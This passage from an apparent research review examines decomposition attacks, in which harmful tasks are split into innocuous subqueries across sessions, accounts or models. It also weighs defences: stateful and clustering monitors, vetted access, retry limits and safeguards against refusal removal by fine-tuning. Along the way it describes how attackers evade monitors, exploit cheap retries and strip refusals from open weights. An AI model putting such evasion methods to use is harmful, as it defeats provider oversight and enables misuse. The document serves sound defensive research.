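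The number of matched requests is also artificial, because it depends on how many successful rewrites the language models produced rather than how many people want each function. The main collection excludes tasks with fewer than ten matches for some piece, yet according to the formula, real tasks with a rarely wanted piece are the easiest to defend. In tests with only one harmless request for each attack request, two monitors within the caps reduced first-attempt success to 40% and 65%. With five attempts, success rose to 84% and 100%.

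The 1% cap is also a choice. It applies to people who request the same functions as the attacker, and these people may be a tiny share of all users. They made 0.061% of the ordinary requests in the retry tests, so denying a quarter of their requests would affect only about 0.016% of ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues fairly object that counting unrelated traffic makes the denials look rarer without reducing the harm to the people affected. But a provider could ask this small group for proof of identity or purpose, particularly where the possible harm is severe.

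### Free identities and cheap retries

The theory assumes that attackers can obtain new accounts at negligible cost and that the provider cannot link these accounts to each other. The copying campaigns that Anthropic traced suggest that this is difficult at scale. But a decomposition attack may need only four accounts, which would leave far fewer traces, so the assumption is more realistic for a single small attack than for a long campaign.

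The assumption that retries are independent is stronger. In the example with four pieces, a 30% pass rate might mean that every request has a 30% chance of getting through. It might instead mean that the monitor always passes the same 30% of pieces and always blocks the rest, in which case the chance of getting all four pieces would stay at 0.8% however many times the attacker tried. Real monitors probably fall between these extremes, because rewording a request sometimes changes the decision. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of retries with real rewritten requests as well as with the formula, so their evidence does not depend only on assuming independence.

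Unlimited retries make success nearly certain only if a blocked request has no further consequences. Suppose instead that each block gives the provider a 20% chance of ending the whole campaign, for instance by tracing and closing all the attacker's accounts. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker then has a 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 68% chance of getting any one piece before this happens, and about a 22% chance of getting all four. If each block ended the campaign half the time, the attacker would get all four less than 5% of the time.

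## How providers can detect and limit split requests

A provider can examine a single request, a whole conversation, an account's history or the traffic of all its users. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that take several messages, found that how an attacker spreads a harmful goal determines which of these views reveals it. Wider views reveal more attacks, but they cost more to run and inspect more innocent people's conversations. A provider can also make failed attempts more expensive or ask users for information not in their messages, such as proof of identity.

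### Monitors that read one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor is a language model that rereads the conversation after each new message and rates how likely the conversation is to serve a harmful goal. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) and presented a collection of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Two later studies tested monitors of this kind and got very different results.

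*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* turned those tasks into 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations with an agent. When allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the current message detected 78% of the harmful ones. A monitor that saw the whole conversation detected 96%, and one of the 2025 prompts detected 94%.

These monitors often flagged conversations too early. The benchmark marks a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful step until the goal is completed. The whole-conversation monitor's first flag fell inside this window at most 17% of the time. Many of its early flags came on the user's message just before the window, a small error, but others came on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Asking the monitor to rate the agent's latest action instead of the whole conversation raised the figure to 43%,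 and the best design reached 50%.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that a monitor also needs to read the reply before the user does. The same question might get a general answer or the last detail an attacker needs, and a monitor that reads only questions cannot tell these cases apart. Let xₜ be the conversation so far, the new question and the draft reply, and let Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 if all of this would be enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g. The right moment to block is

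t\* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

The monitor, TurnGate, is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It was trained first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at t\* and penalized it for blocking earlier or later, or for interrupting a harmless conversation. The data were 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and hacking and 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical language. The table gives the results in per cent.

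| Monitor | Harmful, missed or stopped too late | Harmful, stopped too early | Harmless, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 83.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 27.8 | 16.0 |
| TurnGate | 17.7 | 40.9 | 16.6 |

The sequential monitor did much worse here than in the other benchmark, probably because the harmless conversations were so similar to the harmful ones. Most real conversations would be easier to recognize as harmless. After reinforcement learning, TurnGate had less than half as many misses and did not interrupt many more harmless conversations, but it reduced its misses partly by blocking earlier.

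TurnGate's accuracy also depends on the subjects it was trained on. When it trained only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the harmful hacking conversations, compared with 21% when it trained on hacking. All the conversations came from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting requests, and only 15% of these were set aside for the test, so the results cover about 60 harmful goals. Shen and colleagues report a negligible delay per turn, but a provider that checks complete replies cannot show them word by word as the model writes them.

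### Monitors that compare many accounts

A monitor that reads only one conversation cannot see earlier subqueries if an orchestrator starts a new session for each one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* to test a monitor that compares accounts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37% when it could delegate disguised pieces to separate GPT-5.2 agents.

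The study also compares an agent loop with a fixed split, which the consultant experiments did not do. On 12 exercises, attempted three times each, the same two models succeeded in 28% of runs when the subqueries followed a fixed plan and in 64% when the weak model chose each request after reading the previous answer. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 44%. This result directly supports the first of the 2024 predictions, but the exercises were few and the researchers chose them to leave room for uplift. GPT-5.2 also did not refuse them consistently, since it solved many when asked directly.

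The monitor processes each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers.
3. The system adds the request to the nearest existing cluster of requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

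Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. Few requests reached the last step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the clustering monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged conversations separately caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the separate-conversation monitor caught 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Catching 85% of attacks at this ratio raised the false-alarm rate to 4.3% for the clustering monitor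 and 9.0% for the other.

Clustering therefore helps, but it isn't accurate enough to justify automatic punishment. One test stream contained 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would mean wrongly refusing about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the total number of attack conversations. Attackers are probably much rarer in real traffic.

Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it, and their findings led to design changes. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse similar attempts across accounts. Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partly complete a task.

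### Matching requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. The system uses two small models that convert text into numbers. The first finds near-copies of earlier requests, and the system repeats its earlier decisions on them. The second is trained on examples to give similar numbers to the pieces of one harmful task, even when they concern different subjects. TwinGate blocks a new request if its numbers from the second model are close enough to those of any earlier request.

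The data contained 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless ones. The same models split both kinds of task, so TwinGate could not succeed just by detecting a particular model's writing style. On tasks outside its training data, it blocked at least one piece in 76% of the harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it made its first block at position 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

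At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request, a user who sends 100 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. The harmless requests in the test were also fairly easy to clear, because they came from general collections of instructions and the researchers had removed any that Llama Guard flagged. Specialists who ask about the same subjects as attackers would probably trigger more false alarms. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested that situation, and its monitors did far worse.

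TwinGate reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to it reached at most 18%, even with a copy of its weights, and further attempts barely helped. The system also stores failed attempts, so each retry gives it another request to match, and retrying helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent chance of success.

On four data-centre GPUs, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second and made 99% of its decisions in under 300 milliseconds, while filters based on larger language models managed about 200 requests a second. Storage is a tighter limit than speed, because one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory held only about 6 million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at full speed (6,000,000 / 1,700 ≈ 3,500 seconds). Merging similar requests preserved most of the accuracy with a quarter of the storage. Covering a longer period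 requires more hardware and means keeping records of people's requests for longer.

### One attacker among 10,000 users

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the monitor would flag 90 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 other users. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 flagged users would be attackers. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

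A second check can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users stay flagged, so 45% of the flags are correct. But two monitors that read the same messages will probably make many of the same mistakes, because a toxicologist's questions may look alarming to both. A check that uses new information helps more, as account-level history did in the 2025 biology benchmark.

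Human reviewers can consider such information, but reviewing cases takes a lot of time. At an assumed ten minutes per case, checking 10,089 users would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. OpenAI says in its policy on possible violence that it uses human review because automated systems can miss a user's intent. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

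Most flags are wrong when attackers are this rare, so a provider should base its response to a flag on how strong the evidence is. It could ask a flagged user to explain a request or prove their identity, which harms an innocent person much less than closing their account.

### Identity checks and vetted access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of vetted access for cybersecurity in February, alongside stronger basic safeguards for everyone. In April, the company added tiers, and the highest gave approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a limited preview of a newer model in May. OpenAI bases the programme on a principle from its cybersecurity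 action plan, that more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting and monitoring. The company also lists security commitments and limits on use.

Individual members must pass a government ID check and other identity checks. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required those using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security, while organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential protected by a physical device. Members without one return to ordinary access.

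Anthropic chose a narrower release for its Mythos Preview model. In April, it was giving only about 40 organizations access because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. A small group of users is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who defend computer systems.

Vetted access can indirectly make split tasks harder to complete. If few ordinary users want an essential piece of a task, the provider can refuse that piece by default and still supply it to researchers who have verified their identity. But this only works if the piece looks sensitive. Ordinary programming questions, which made up much of the help in the consultant experiments, would never trigger the identity check.

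Identity checks also have limits. A passkey protects a member's account from theft but does not stop a dishonest member, who would have access to a more permissive model than other users. When access is resold, checking the reseller does not identify the reseller's customers. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit its permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

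### Limits on accounts, retries and detail

Banning an account does little to stop an attacker who can open a new one for free and get the same access. A provider could allow new accounts fewer requests, or limit sensitive subjects to accounts with a longer history. These limits give the provider time to collect evidence, but they also restrict legitimate newcomers, including students and small security firms.

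Limits on retries would make existing monitors more effective. When Shen and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to TurnGate, the attacker achieved 26% of the harmful goals with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds, or 25 attempts. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success, the attacker would have achieved 78% of the goals in five rounds (1 − 0.74⁵). The lower actual figure suggests that TurnGate consistently blocked the attacker on some goals. A provider that pauses an account after a few blocked requests could keep attackers closer to the 26% success rate. However, ordinary users also reword requests after a refusal, so a strict limit would lock some of them out.

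A provider can also answer with less detail. A general explanation may satisfy a student without giving an attacker the missing step. This might work best against weak orchestrators, since research on harmless tasks found that a small model benefited more from exact instructions than from general advice. But in the experiment by Liao and colleagues, partial refusals often still contained something usable. A chemist or security engineer may also need the omitted detail just as much as an attacker.

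If an attacker sends requests to several companies, no provider has a complete record. Companies could share the technical traces of confirmed attacks, such as server addresses and payment patterns, as Anthropic did publicly for some of its 2026 cases. This affects few innocent people, but matching subqueries across companies would require comparing large numbers of ordinary conversations. One company's false alarm could also make someone lose access at all the others.

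### Safeguards on the weak model

Developers could also try to deprive attackers of compliant weak models by making refusals harder to remove from published weights, but results so far are poor. *TamperBench* found a successful form of tampering for every open model it tested, including the five with extra defences.

Providers have more control when the training runs on their computers. Some companies let customers supply tasks and a reward function, and carry out the reinforcement learning for them. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer can misuse such a service to remove a model's refusals for as little as $20. The experiment used Tinker, a commercial training service, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and raised the model's average harmfulness score on HarmBench requests from 0.25 to 79.2 out of 100.

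Their defence, Bait, tests the customer's reward function. For each prompt, the provider normally sends the customer a group of the model's answers to score. Bait sometimes replaces a few of them with openly harmful answers from another model, and then calculates

δ = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the model's own answers

A reward function that favours harm will usually give the planted answers higher scores. If δ is zero or more, Bait reverses the signs of the rewards, so training discourages the behaviour the customer wanted.

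Huang and colleagues tested Bait on their own system with small Qwen models. In the main test, a fifth of the training tasks were harmful. Training raised the model's harmfulness score from 6.75 to 28.6 without Bait but only to 6.8 with it, and Bait did not reduce accuracy on the legitimate task. Bait also helped on two other legitimate tasks, but less reliably. In one, it lowered the harmfulness score from 61.1 to 22.0, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs.

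Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged about 75% of the groups of answers to harmless tasks. This did little damage because the model was failing all its attempts at that stage, so every reward was zero and reversing the signs changed nothing. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups, or about 30% when the attacker knew how it worked, but even then the trained model was not much more harmful. Bait added 3.8% to training time and 47% to memory use.

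Bait detects training that rewards harmful text, so it would not detect someone training an orchestrator to direct a larger model on mathematics or trivia. Companies train orchestrators this way for ordinary reasons, and a provider could hardly forbid it.

Neither approach covers every local model. Stronger safeguards in future models do not change the weights people have already downloaded, and a hosting company cannot inspect training on someone else's hardware. An attacker also needs only one capable model that complies, so the protection depends on the least careful developer.

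### Tests of combined models

Jones and colleagues argue that a model's safety depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have. If they are right, developers need to test new models together with weak ones. An evaluator would choose tasks that a permissive open model fails, let that model consult the new one, and compare the results with further attempts by the open model alone.

Jones, Russinovich, Kothamasu and their colleagues published tests of combinations of models that developers had already released, so the results came too late to influence those releases. AISI's comparison of open and closed models and the joint exercise by several government institutes tested each model separately. Separate tests help identify which open models are capable enough to be useful partners, but they do not measure the uplift from combining models.

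Developers could add such tests to their existing processes for managing severe risks, such as those OpenAI describes in its Preparedness Framework and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with the EU's AI Act in mind. Testing every possible pair of models would be impractical, but a few strong open models with their refusals removed would cover the most likely cases. Evaluators would have to repeat the tests as new open models come out, because the results would go out of date.

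### Privacy and access for researchers

A stateful monitor has to store conversations, or numerical summaries of them, and compare them across users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes monitors as surveillance mechanisms and warns that good detection scores do not make a monitor ready to control real traffic. In its tests, on most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent had immediately refused the harmful request. Reviewers checking those flags would read private conversations in which the existing safeguard had already worked.

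Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may need a provider to delete their data immediately, but a monitor cannot connect requests that the provider has not kept. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers who require immediate deletion, so a security team could have to choose between confidentiality and the tools it needs.

Vetting also burdens legitimate users. An independent researcher may find it harder to prove a professional purpose than an employee of a large company, and some people lack suitable documents or have good reason not to share them. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that the passkey rule prevents customers from fully automating their use of the vetted service. This hinders defenders who want to scan software continuously, while attackers running an unrestricted local model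 face no such limit.
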